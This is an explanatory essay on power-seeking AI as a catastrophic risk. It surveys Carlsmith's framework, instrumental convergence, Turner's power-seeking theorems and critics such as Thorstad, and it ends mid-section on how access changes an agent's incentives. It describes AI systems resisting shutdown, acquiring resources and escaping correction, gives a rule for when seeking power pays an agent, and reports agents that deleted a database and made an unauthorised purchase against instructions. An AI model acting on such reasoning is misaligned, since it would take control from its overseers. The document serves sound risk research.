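# Power-seeking AI as a catastrophic risk, and how access to the outside world may raise it

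## What is meant by a power-seeking AI system

Researchers who study the long-term risks of artificial intelligence use the phrase "power-seeking AI" for a system that works to gain or keep money, computing power, information, influence or other general means of getting things done, in ways its designers did not intend. Companies are building AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps by, for example, running code and using websites. Researchers worry that a very capable agent could end up pursuing an objective somewhat different from the one its designers had in mind. Having more money or computers and staying switched on would help with almost any objective. An agent that could work this out might act on it, and people who tried to correct it would then be in its way. If it gained enough power, humans might permanently lose the ability to correct, restrain or stop such systems. Philosophers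 call such an outcome an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or otherwise.

An agent with a bank account, an internet connection and people who answer its emails has more ways to gain power than the same agent on a computer with no outside connection.

Experts disagree about the risk from power-seeking AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of the research for policymakers, some find even human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Most software and a good deal of AI fall outside the argument for this risk, so it helps to know what kind of system the argument is about before taking sides.

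### Three properties

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021), a philosopher then working at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, builds a six-premise argument for catastrophe and gives each premise a probability. He limits the argument to what he calls APS systems, which combine advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.

A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that, when done very well, bring real power in today's world. Carlsmith's examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. This is a weaker requirement than "human-level AI" or "superintelligence", since a system could meet it by excelling at a few such tasks and being very bad at everything else. The system can be a single program or many smaller ones working together,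 provided the whole more or less fully automates the task. Carlsmith admits that the threshold is imprecise, and he deliberately sets it low enough to include some systems that would pose little threat by themselves.

A system engages in agentic planning if it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of how the world works. The standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. Carlsmith leaves open whether a machine really does this internally. He requires only that the system behave enough like something that chooses actions for their expected results that people can predict its behavior by treating it that way. Saying that an AI system has "objectives" therefore doesn't imply that it feels anything.

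AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, passes this test because it uses a model of the game to choose moves that lead towards a win. A thermostat fails, and so does a forest fire, even one that spreads reliably. Writing a plan is not enough to pass. GPT-3, a text-predicting model that OpenAI released in 2020, could write an excellent business plan if prompted, but it would not be writing the plan as a step towards running the business, and none of its objectives would depend on whether anybody followed the plan.

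The definition does not require the objectives to be simple, long-term or the same from one situation to the next, and the planning can be spread across several components. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its chief executive with four programs: one generates strategies, another predicts how each strategy would affect earnings, another predicts whether a panel of human judges would find it legal and ethical, and the last divides the strategy into tasks for other systems. Together the programs pursue higher earnings, even if none of them does so alone.

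A planning system has strategic awareness if the models it plans with can predict, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining or losing power over people and the physical world. A rough test is whether the system could work out, about as well as a human, what it could do with more computing power, or what would happen if it tried to prevent people from switching it off. AlphaGo fails this test because, although it plans very well, its model covers only the Go board and doesn't represent computers, electricity or people. Carlsmith thought the self-driving cars of 2021 failed too, since their models covered little beyond roads and traffic. A chatbot that writes a good essay on the uses of more computing power has the relevant knowledge, but it qualifies only if it also uses that knowledge to make its own plans.

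The argument needs planning and strategic awareness because they connect the usefulness of power to what a system does. A program that cannot represent the benefits of extra computers cannot act on them. Capability determines whether the system is a concern. The list may be incomplete. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways in which AI could fail catastrophically, distinguishes skill at technical problems from strategic competence, the ability to anticipate how others will respond and to adapt when a first attempt fails. An agent might accurately represent what money would do for it and still be bad at getting any from people who object. Carlsmith's capability condition covers strategic competence only where the tasks in question include strategy or persuasion. He also writes that confusion about concepts such as planning and objectives is one of his top candidates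 for how arguments of this type might mislead.

### Power, misalignment and power-seeking

"Power" here means whatever helps many different agents reach many different goals in a given environment, including money, computing power, energy, information, social influence and staying in operation. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) ties the term to instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would find the same intermediate goals useful. It does not use "power" in the everyday political or economic sense. Carlsmith suggests that "options-seeking" might be a less misleading name, since power gives an agent more things it could do next.

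Carlsmith calls behaviour misaligned when the designers did not intend it and it results from a problem with the system's objectives. A program that tries to make money on the stock market and misjudges a share price has failed, but it is not misaligned, because its objective was the intended one. Misaligned behaviour tends to look competent. Carlsmith compares it to an employee stealing from the company rather than giving a bad presentation.

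The distinction is imprecise because Carlsmith has no rigorous way to trace a given failure to a system's objectives, and because "intended" is ambiguous. If designers think a system will quite likely seize resources against their wishes but release it anyway, he counts the seizure as unintended, though he concedes that this choice is not particularly principled. For working purposes, he assumes that designers generally do not intend their systems to lie, steal, harm people or resist shutdown.

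Power-seeking means active efforts by an AI system to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend, because of problems with its objectives. Carlsmith's example is an AI system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply towns A and B, but because of a flaw in its objectives, it supplies only town A during certain storms. This is misaligned behaviour and may do serious harm in town B, but it is not power-seeking. The system would be seeking power if it hacked into extra computers to calculate better ways of getting electricity to town A, or if it resisted engineers who tried to take the grid out of its control.

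The hacking is more worrying than the blackout. A system that merely favours town A can do only as much damage as its existing control over the grid allows, and it will not resist when engineers step in to fix it. Most technological accidents are like this. Contamination from a nuclear plant, for example, is hard to clean up, but it does not work against the cleaners. A power-seeking agent would resist the people trying to contain it, and might succeed if it were more capable than they were. Carlsmith notes that pathogens and computer viruses come closer because they are good at spreading themselves, although they do not plan.

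This is a good reason to think that power-seeking failures are the most likely to become permanent. But a system that never seeks power can still be unsafe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that an error can have large consequences even if the system does not plan against human opposition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes "passive" loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for so many important decisions that they gradually lose control over events. And some power-seeking is not very alarming. Carlsmith credits the researcher Ben Garfinkel with the example of a robot police officer that pins down the wrong person but otherwise does what people tell it.

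### Access, affordances and permissions

Carlsmith's properties all describe the system itself, not its surroundings, and he says explicitly that a system that can only answer questions may still count as an agent. An APS system could in principle exist with hardly any real-world access, meaning channels through which it can affect things outside the place where it runs. Typical channels are an internet connection, rented computers in a data centre, software tools and conversations with people.

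*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a study of how policymakers could keep AI systems under control, distinguishes affordances from permissions, which the word "access" tends to blur together. An affordance is a resource or opportunity to act that a system's surroundings give it, such as an email account. A permission authorises the system to do particular things with those affordances. The study defines capability as what the system can do under ideal conditions, with all the resources it needs.

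A system can have any one of these without the others. A model may be able to write good emails but have no account to send them from and no permission to send them. A weak program may run on a computer with an open internet connection that it is neither able nor authorised to use. A company may authorise a system to publish on social media before the system can reach the site or write a post. The *Playbook* also uses social media to separate affordance from permission, comparing a system that can reach a site and read the posts but has no permission to publish with one that has permission but cannot reach the site.

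Whether an agent can use an affordance without permission depends on how the permission is enforced. Engineers can build the system so that unauthorised actions fail, or they can rely on an instruction, which the agent may not follow. The *Playbook* describes an AI system that deleted an entire database despite instructions not to modify the code. It also describes how OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase after its user had told it only to find the cheapest option, although OpenAI had trained it to ask for consent before irreversible actions such as purchases. Both systems had the capability and the affordance but not the permission. Neither case is power-seeking, since nothing in the *Playbook*'s account suggests that the systems were gaining or defending power.

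Carlsmith distinguishes a system that would not seek power on any physically possible input from one that will not do so on the inputs it actually receives. He says people ultimately care about the second, weaker property, but relying on it means predicting or controlling those inputs. That is harder for an agent that reads the open internet and corresponds with strangers than for one that sees a fixed set of documents.

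### From a chess robot to the agents of 2026

The idea of power-seeking AI is older than the systems it now concerns. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), published in conference proceedings in early 2008, argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", including drives to protect themselves and acquire resources. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it. He gave a ten-minute version of the argument in a March 2008 conference talk, transcribed in Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), using the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot resists being unplugged because it can't play chess when it is switched off. It also breaks into other machines to copy itself, and steals resources. The example assumes that the robot's model of the world extends beyond the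 chessboard. A game-playing program whose model is limited to the board, such as AlphaGo, can be extremely strong and have no use for any of this behaviour.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) credits Omohundro's pioneering papers for the idea but objects that the word "drive" suggests an inner urge. People file their tax returns because failing to would interfere with so much else, he observes, not because they have a drive to file them. He instead explains the idea in terms of agents' reasons. Some intermediate goals raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* makes the same case, and Carlsmith takes his list of such goals from it.

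Bostrom was writing mainly about hypothetical machines far beyond any human. Carlsmith also included less capable systems, which he called APS systems, and did not rely on the assumption, central to Omohundro's talk, that advanced agents will act as if maximising a single numerical measure of value. He treated the link between misalignment and power-seeking as an empirical claim that could be false of the systems developers actually train. In 2021 he thought existing AI lacked planning, strategic awareness or both. In a February 2025 essay he added further conditions, for instance that an agent must be coherent enough not to abandon a plan for other priorities, but he judged that existing agents already met many of the requirements on agency and motivation.

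The agents of late 2026 are strong but uneven in capability and planning. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report fast progress in the skills needed for AI research. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI expects of its own employees. Strategic awareness is harder to judge because the nearest thing researchers measure is situational awareness, a model's ability to use information about itself and its circumstances. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes leading models as starting to show situational awareness reliably in tests, though Uuk and colleagues found that the evidence on systems up to mid-2025 tilted weakly against it.

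## Why power would be useful for many different goals

A system built to prove mathematical theorems could use money to pay research assistants or rent computers to search for proofs, even though it has no final goal that involves money. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) use this example in *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, to explain instrumental convergence, the idea that some things are useful for many different final goals. Money would be just as useful to a system that sold shoes or mapped the seabed.

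### From a final goal to an interest in power

An agent may rank possible outcomes and choose actions based on the outcomes they lead to. The more outcomes it can bring about, the more likely it is to be able to achieve one it ranks highly, so extra options help with most final goals. An agent that plans with strategic awareness can recognise this, and will probably take some steps to get and keep power.

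Bostrom's list of widely useful intermediate goals has five entries:

- self-preservation
- keeping its present final goals
- better cognition, which makes success more likely at almost anything
- better technology
- resources such as money, energy and materials.

Keeping one's goals is the least obvious of these. Tarsney (2025) explains it in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* with the stock example of a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If someone changed its goal to making as few as possible, there would probably be fewer paperclips, so its current goal gives it a reason to prevent the change.

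An objection to one of the five need not apply to the others. Bales and colleagues report an objection to self-improvement from the legal scholar Peter Salib, who argues that an AI system that cannot control the goals of its improved successor may treat the improvement as a risk to avoid. They also note that resources are of little help to an agent whose goal is to do nothing. An agent's reasons to seek power also depend on the scope of its goal. A robot that fetches coffee needs to survive only until the coffee arrives, so it has little reason to stockpile anything. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) accordingly focuses its argument for power-seeking on systems with broadly scoped goals.

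Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim, so exceptions are possible. He imagines a version of his electrical-grid system that plans strategically to favour town A but never considers plans that involve gaining power. Such a system is logically possible, and training might even produce it, since developers will penalise any power-seeking they see. Carlsmith says this would be great news, but he doubts that it is easy. The system would have to represent the benefits of power accurately, pursue a goal that power would serve, and still ignore every plan that involved gaining it.

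He also points to a simple example of the expected pattern. OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for spotting them, yet both teams learned to take control of the blocks and ramps. This shows that agents can learn to take control of useful objects in training without being rewarded for it. OpenAI wasn't trying to prevent this behavior, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether developers could.

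### What the theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives a mathematical version of the informal argument. It uses Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward. A Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each action in each state, the probabilities of the possible next states. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

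A reward function assigns a number to every state and represents the agent's goal. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count, so an agent with γ close to 1 is very patient. An optimal policy earns the highest expected total of discounted reward.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over a range of reward functions:

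POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for the current state s, and V*(s, γ) is the highest expected total reward the agent can get starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot control which state it is already in. The fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

If rewards are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the average reward. A state where the agent can either stay for good or move to one other state and stay there has a POWER of 2/3 when γ is close to 1. This is because the agent can settle wherever the reward is higher, and the higher of two such rewards averages 2/3.

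The theorems also need a definition of "most goals". For any reward function, one can shuffle which states get which rewards in every possible way, then count how many of the shuffled versions favor each of two actions. Turner and colleagues prove that if the options after one action include a copy of all the options after the other, at least as many versions favor the action with more options as favor the other. This holds for every discount rate and every starting reward function, provided the agent can reach these options only by taking one of the two actions.

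"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves a related result for agents that care only about their long-run average reward. Such an agent tends not to end up in any one resting state if it could settle in several others. Shutdown is a resting state with no way out, so for most reward functions the agent does better to avoid it. In Pac-Man, the agent therefore does better to keep away from the ghost under most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's normal score.

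The theorems cover optimal agents in finite worlds that have the right symmetries and where the agent can see the whole state. They also count every shuffle of the rewards equally. Turner and colleagues point out that many real tasks hide part of the state and that trained systems rarely behave optimally. They say they haven't proved that superintelligent AI will seek power.

The conclusion also isn't true simply by definition. They construct a small environment in which one of two actions leads to a state with more POWER but is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions. This can happen because POWER averages how well the agent does, so a few large gains can outweigh many small losses. Seeking POWER also isn't always harmful. By the same reasoning, a robot crossing a room will tend not to smash a vase, because that would remove options.

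*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that agents act optimally. It requires only that a decision procedure be retargetable, meaning that changing its settings, such as the values the agent gives to outcomes, can move its choice from one set of outcomes to another.

They illustrate this with a Pac-Man game that has three possible endings: the ghost kills Pac-Man, he eats a cherry, or he eats an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. Two of them give the 10 to the ghost and four give it to a fruit. Each assignment that favours death can be turned into two that favour survival, one by swapping the ghost's value with the cherry's and the other by swapping it with the apple's.

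The general theorem works the same way. Suppose that every setting that favours outcomes in set A has n rearrangements that favour outcomes in set B, and that no rearrangement appears twice. Then settings that favour B outnumber settings that favour A by at least n to 1. The theorem covers procedures that don't maximise anything, even picking an ending at random, but not a procedure that chooses the ghost regardless of its settings.

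Turner and Tadepalli suspect that better training methods will be more retargetable. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the learning algorithm DQN never gets out of the first room, so no reward can direct it to anything beyond. Go-Explore explores much better and can probably reach far more of the level, so changing its rewards can change where it ends up. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that extending this to real-world power-seeking is speculation, and add that the results would be no cause for concern if the system's goals matched human interests.

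### A worked example

In a simple case, one action leads to a single final outcome, such as shutdown, and another lets the agent choose among n others. If each of the n + 1 outcomes has a random value, drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, ties have probability zero and each outcome has a 1/(n + 1) chance of being the most valuable. The action with n outcomes is therefore best with probability n/(n + 1), which is 75% when n = 3 and 90% when n = 9, whatever the shape of the distribution.

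Access to the outside world can give an agent more possible outcomes if it stays on, while barely changing what happens if it is shut down. If an internet connection raises the number of outcomes available by staying on from 3 to 9, and shutdown still leads to only one, the share of random goals that favour staying on rises from 75% to 90%.

The 90% figure is the share of hypothetical goals that favor avoiding shutdown, not the chance that a real agent with nine options would resist it. The example leaves out the downsides of reaching the extra outcomes and how much better the best one is, which both affect whether seeking power is worthwhile overall. It also assumes that the outcomes' values are independent. If the nine outcomes are equivalent under the agent's goal, they count as one, and the share falls to 50%.

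Above all, nobody draws the goals of a trained system at random.

### Goals that come from training

Bales and colleagues, following the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, argue that safety depends on the goals future systems actually have. Human intentions, technical limits and training data will all constrain those goals. Instrumental convergence could hold for goals in general and still be irrelevant to the systems people build.

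Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, offer the best formal reply to this. Training constrains an agent's goal only in the situations the training covers. In the video game CoinRun, for example, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. Reaching the coin and reaching the end therefore fitted the agent's experience equally well. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

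Krakovna and Kramar define the training-compatible goal set as all the goals for which the agent's behaviour in training was the best possible. They then suppose the agent enters an unfamiliar situation in which it can shut down or carry on. Because training included none of the states the agent can now reach, swapping the rewards of any two of those states produces another goal that fits the training just as well.

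If the agent is patient enough, a goal that favours shutdown can be turned into one that favours carrying on by swapping the reward for the shutdown state with the reward for a state that the agent can visit repeatedly. This works because the agent can collect the reward at the shutdown state only once, but can collect the reward at the other state many times. With n such repeatable states, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, the same fraction as in the worked example.

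So training doesn't necessarily remove the tendency, but the proof relies on several assumptions. The agent must learn a goal, and training must pick that goal at random from the goals compatible with training. Rewards must never be negative, and the agent must be unable to reach any state from training once it is in the new situation. Shutdown must also be new to the agent, so the theorem doesn't apply if a developer included shutdowns in training.

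The random pick is the hardest of these assumptions to accept because, as the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. He gives the example of choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. If blackmail and murder were added to the options, most shuffles would favour a crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one.

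This is a good objection to reading n/(n + 1) as a probability. It doesn't rule out the possibility that Krakovna and Kramar describe, because two goals can still agree throughout training and diverge afterwards. The remaining dispute is over how often they diverge badly, which counting cannot settle.

Thorstad thinks capable systems trained on vast amounts of text will rarely go so wrong. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

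Carlsmith had already answered this kind of argument in 2021. He expects advanced systems to understand what people want, because they would not be useful otherwise. The difficulty is getting them to pursue those aims for their own sake. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is good evidence of what it understands, but much weaker evidence of how it would act as an agent, which is one reason to run behavioural tests.

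*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that human override hinders an agent whatever its goal. It derives the direction of the agent's incentive to avoid override from assumptions about the agent's persistence, without assuming a distribution over goals. This avoids the objection to counting goals, but the paper leaves the size of the incentive as an open question. Something else the agent values could easily outweigh a small incentive.

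### From useful to catastrophic

Bostrom infers from the usefulness of power that many agents will probably pursue it. Thorstad argues that this inference needs separate support. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument for catastrophe also requires agents to pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

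A defender can fairly reply that Thorstad's scruples are part of his goals, and that an agent with weaker scruples, or none, would have less reason to hold back. The usefulness of power gives an agent a reason to seek it, but whether the agent does so depends on what else it values. The case for catastrophe therefore needs a separate argument that developers will fail to instil enough restraint.

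Thorstad also objects that the theorems of Turner and colleagues mostly concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, rather than disempowering people. Avoiding shutdown would help explain why people could not stop an AI system that was already trying to disempower them, but not why the system would try. Turner and colleagues do suggest that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but this is a conjecture extrapolated from their results.

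Tarsney fills part of the gap by bringing survival, information and resources under a single account of power, although he admits that his case for resources rests on a good deal of idealisation. He leaves open when gaining power means taking it from others. In his example, friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with any topping another suggested, so each has complete power over the order without reducing anyone else's. Power becomes at least partly a contest when agents want different things and won't give way. Thorstad's objection to treating the theorems as proofs of human disempowerment therefore still holds, though a serious conflict of goals would make a contest for power much more likely.

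In another objection, Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a huge network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. The agent does only harmless things there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going in, so developers could solve the problem by telling their systems about Dreamland. Thorstad argues that if this sounds absurd, it must be because a sophisticated agent would see little difference between all those states and a single shutdown state. But in that case, we learn little about shutdown by counting states.

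The best response is to accept this and count only the differences that matter to the agent's goal. A system whose goal is to build houses would build none in Dreamland, however many sheep it counted, so the whole network is worth the same to it as shutdown. Staying active in the real world could lead to outcomes with many houses or with few. This preserves the intuition behind the theorems, but it assumes that the agent's goals concern the outside world, which is the kind of assumption the counting was meant to avoid.

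### How much the claim predicts

In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, examined what follows if an agent's desires are random. According to *The Veto Variable*, random desires make some choices more likely than others but do not guarantee any of them. Gallow still finds a bias towards preserving one's desires and towards choices that leave more options open later.

Gallow doesn't think this amounts to a bias towards taking over. According to Thorstad, Gallow argues that disempowering humans could even close off options, for example by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. Bales and colleagues observe that Gallow's negative results also assume randomly chosen desires. If real systems' goals are far from random, we may learn as little about them from his results as from the theorems.

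Tarsney reaches a more favourable conclusion with a more general model. In it, an agent maximises expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The agent's values are random, which here means that no outcome is favoured in advance, any pattern of values is possible, and the agent isn't indifferent to everything. Tarsney measures power by the range of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) that the agent can bring about.

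If one position offers every lottery over outcomes that another offers, plus some more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to choose the first. If that position extends the range of lotteries in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent will almost certainly choose it. It would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get there.

Gallow worries that results like this are trivial, because power defined as a cost-free ability to get what you want is obviously useful. Tarsney grants that his proofs are elementary but thinks they are still informative, because they show that an agent may give something up to gain power and because they cover several items on Bostrom's list at once, including survival. If a surviving agent can always choose to do nothing, it keeps the one lottery over outcomes it would have had if it were destroyed, and usually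 gains others.

The more serious limitation is that real choices involve trade-offs. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will prefer. His proof works for three or more outcomes, but suppose there are ten. In position A, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In position B, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 25%, leaving each of the others at about 8%.

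Whether position A or position B is more powerful can depend on what an agent values. An agent that is easy to please, with nine outcomes worth 1 and one worth 0, can expect a value of 1 in A and about 0.92 in B, so it prefers A. An agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and nine worth 0, can expect about 0.11 in A and 0.25 in B, so it prefers B. We can't tell which position a random agent is more likely to choose unless we know which kind of agent is more common.

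Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence contains some truth but may not predict much, except for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that could bring about almost any outcome almost at will would be well placed to pursue whatever it valued, so the problem of comparing different kinds of power mostly disappears. Such an agent would find power tempting unless it already expected to do very well without it or getting it required very large sacrifices. The theory is far less useful in a world where many powers compete and none can hope for that much control.

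This limits what we can learn from the theory about today's agents. The theory is most informative about systems capable enough to overpower everyone else, which are also the systems we have the least evidence about.

### Objections from human nature and evolution

Other critics think the idea projects human ambition onto machines. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the researchers Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun have argued along these lines. On this view, people crave power because evolution favoured ancestors who got it, and AI systems have no such history.

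Carlsmith answers that some versions of this objection miss the argument, which is that power helps with most objectives. That would hold even for a planner with no evolutionary past, so nobody needs to reason that AI systems will seek power because humans do. The theorems of Turner and colleagues support him here, since they don't rely on human psychology. Carlsmith adds that some proposed ways of training AI resemble evolution in various respects.

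He takes a better version of the objection seriously. Evolution had no aim of producing creatures that don't seek power, while AI developers can try to build systems that don't, and this may not be very hard. Developers can penalise the power-seeking they observe, but it is uncertain whether this would remove the tendency in situations they never tested.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that convergence scenarios tend to picture an agent with one overriding goal that determines everything it does, whereas humans and other evolved agents have no single measure of value. This is a good criticism of stories about machines that turn the world into paperclips.

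Having many goals does less to weaken the general claim that power is useful, because an agent with many goals can still find money useful for most of them. Turner and Tadepalli's result doesn't require an agent to have a single goal, or even to maximise anything. Having several goals can limit how far the agent goes in seeking power, since it may care about some of the things that grabbing power would destroy. Whether AI systems will have several goals like this depends on how people train them.

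The simplest objection is that most people don't seek much power. They care about staying alive and having food and a home, and they think people who want much more are greedy. Most people can plan and understand how power works, so those abilities alone can't be enough to make someone want to be a dictator.

Carlsmith thinks people's circumstances explain much of their restraint in seeking power, though he accepts that power-seeking depends on an agent's abilities, objectives and circumstances together. Most people are about as capable as those around them. They face laws and social pressure, and many ways of gaining power would violate their ethics. It makes little sense for most of them to devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, because the effort is enormous and the chance of success is small, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

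Thorstad puts more weight on values, saying that most people would find world domination unappealing even if they thought they could achieve it. The two explanations are compatible, but they lead to different expectations about AI. If values are the main thing restraining people, an AI system that has learned decent values might stay restrained even when power is easy to get. But if people are restrained mainly by their circumstances, a system much more capable than the people around it could behave very differently from an ordinary person. Carlsmith suggests that the conditions that restrain people might also help control AI systems whose objectives are not quite right.

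## When seeking power would pay, and how access changes the calculation

An agent can find power useful and still do better by behaving well. Getting power takes effort, the attempt can fail, and the agent may already be content with what it can achieve in its assigned job. As Thorstad objects, the usefulness of power does not by itself show that an agent will seek it. Carlsmith similarly writes in his February 2025 essay that some of his earlier work left the idea of instrumental convergence too vague. He argues that predicting what an agent will do requires considering all its options and motives together.

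He therefore lists three groups of conditions for the deliberate power-seeking that features in most loss-of-control scenarios. They concern the agent's agency, motivation and incentives.

### Agency and motivation

To meet the conditions on agency, an agent must be able to plan, have strategic awareness, and be coherent enough to carry out a plan. It must also think of a plan that involves seeking power.

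An agent that hasn't thought of a way to seek power might reject the idea if it occurred to it, or might act on it. Most employees have never considered embezzling from their company, and would reject the idea at once if they did. Carlsmith contrasts them with a sociopath who feels no guilt and would gladly rob an elderly neighbour, but hasn't thought of it. He is more worried about relying on the sociopath's failure to think of the robbery, because safety then depends on a very capable agent continuing to miss an option it would want to take.

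To have a motive for seeking power, the agent must care at least a little about some outcome in the world, over a period long enough to gain power and then use it. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from a lot of extra computing power but have no time to steal any. Carlsmith thinks many useful tasks are too short to encourage large-scale power-seeking, but others are longer, such as helping a company grow over five years or managing somebody's retirement savings. He sees no strong commercial reason to build systems that care about the unlimited future, though developers might create one by accident. For example, they might train a system to be harmless and end up with one that aims to minimise harm centuries from now.

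Carlsmith expects agents to meet most of these conditions by default, since companies want AI systems that work like very good employees. He is much less sure about incentives.

### The employee who considers stealing

The incentive condition is that seeking power must make sense for the agent overall. Carlsmith compares the agent's best option that involves seeking power with its best option that doesn't, and gives the example of an employee considering hacking into her company's payment system.

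She puts her chances at about 50-50. If she succeeds, she gets about $10 million, but she has to leave behind her normal life, move to another country and take on a new identity. If she fails, she may simply not get into the system, or she may get in and be caught later by the company or the police.

Her choice depends on the odds and on four attitudes, which Carlsmith calls satisfaction, ambition, inhibition and failure aversion. Satisfaction is how happy she is to keep her job at her current salary. Ambition is how much she wants $10 million that she can spend only while on the run. Inhibition is how much she minds lying and stealing to get it. Failure aversion is how much she wants to avoid the outcomes of a failed theft, which range from a wasted evening to prison.

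An AI system's ambition has to be judged against the power it could actually gain. Carlsmith's 2024 version of the essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, gives the example of someone who would like to be handed a peaceful and flourishing kingdom, but could take it only by using nuclear weapons, which would leave a wasteland. An AI system would also gain less if it needed help from other AI systems that have different goals and want a share.

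### A rule for the choice

Carlsmith sets out the framework in words and diagrams, without a formula. As a simplification, one can turn it into a rule. Seeking power pays if

p(A − I) − (1 − p)F > S

Here p is the agent's estimate of its chance of success, A is the value of the prize, I is the agent's dislike of what it must do to get the prize, F is its dislike of failure, and S is the value of behaving well. All the values are the agent's own, so harm to other people counts only as far as the agent cares about it.

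Suppose, with invented numbers, that A = 100, I = 20, F = 50 and S = 10. If p is 0.05, the left side is 0.05 × 80 − 0.95 × 50 = −43.5. That is far below 10, so the agent does better to behave. If p rises to 0.5 and the agent's goals stay the same, the left side is 40 − 25 = 15. That is above 10, so the agent does better to seek power.

Rearranging the rule gives the chance of success at which the choice flips:

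p = (S + F) / (A − I + F)

With these numbers, the required chance of success is 60/130, or about 0.46. It falls to 0.125 if the agent would lose nothing by failing. If the agent dislikes what it would have to do more than it values what it would gain, so that I is greater than A, no chance of success is high enough to make seeking power worthwhile.

The formula subtracts I only when the agent succeeds, because the 2024 version of the framework defines inhibition by what the agent would have to do in the successful cases. A thief who is caught has usually lied and stolen too, so F has to include inhibitions about what the agent does in the failed cases. If F left these out and the formula subtracted all of I whether or not the agent succeeded, the left side at p = 0.5 would be 5 instead of 15, and the agent would behave. The rule is therefore better for showing which way a change pushes an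 agent than for predicting what a particular system will do.

Carlsmith assumes only that an agent gives more weight to outcomes it thinks more likely, and that its feelings about what it would gain, how it would gain it and the risk of failure can be more or less separated. The agent doesn't have to calculate expected values strictly. These feelings can't always be separated. For example, a person may turn down money because taking it in those circumstances would be greedy, which is a judgement about the whole choice.

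There is some evidence that language models choose in roughly this way when money is at stake. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine contracts for coding tasks. A model that accepted a contract gained $1 if it solved the task and lost $1 if it didn't. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve about half of them. Before each decision, the model estimated its chance of success.

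All the models' decisions were roughly consistent with maximising expected utility, given their own estimates. Many of the larger models also became much choosier with experience, though their estimates fell comparatively little. Barkan and colleagues interpret this as aversion to risk, which would mean a larger F in the formula. But the contracts were honest, so the experiment didn't test the models' inhibitions and is only weak evidence of how a model would weigh a theft.

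### What access adds

In Carlsmith's example, most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Here p is close to 1, and I and F are close to 0. Founding a billion-dollar company offers a similar A, but p is tiny.

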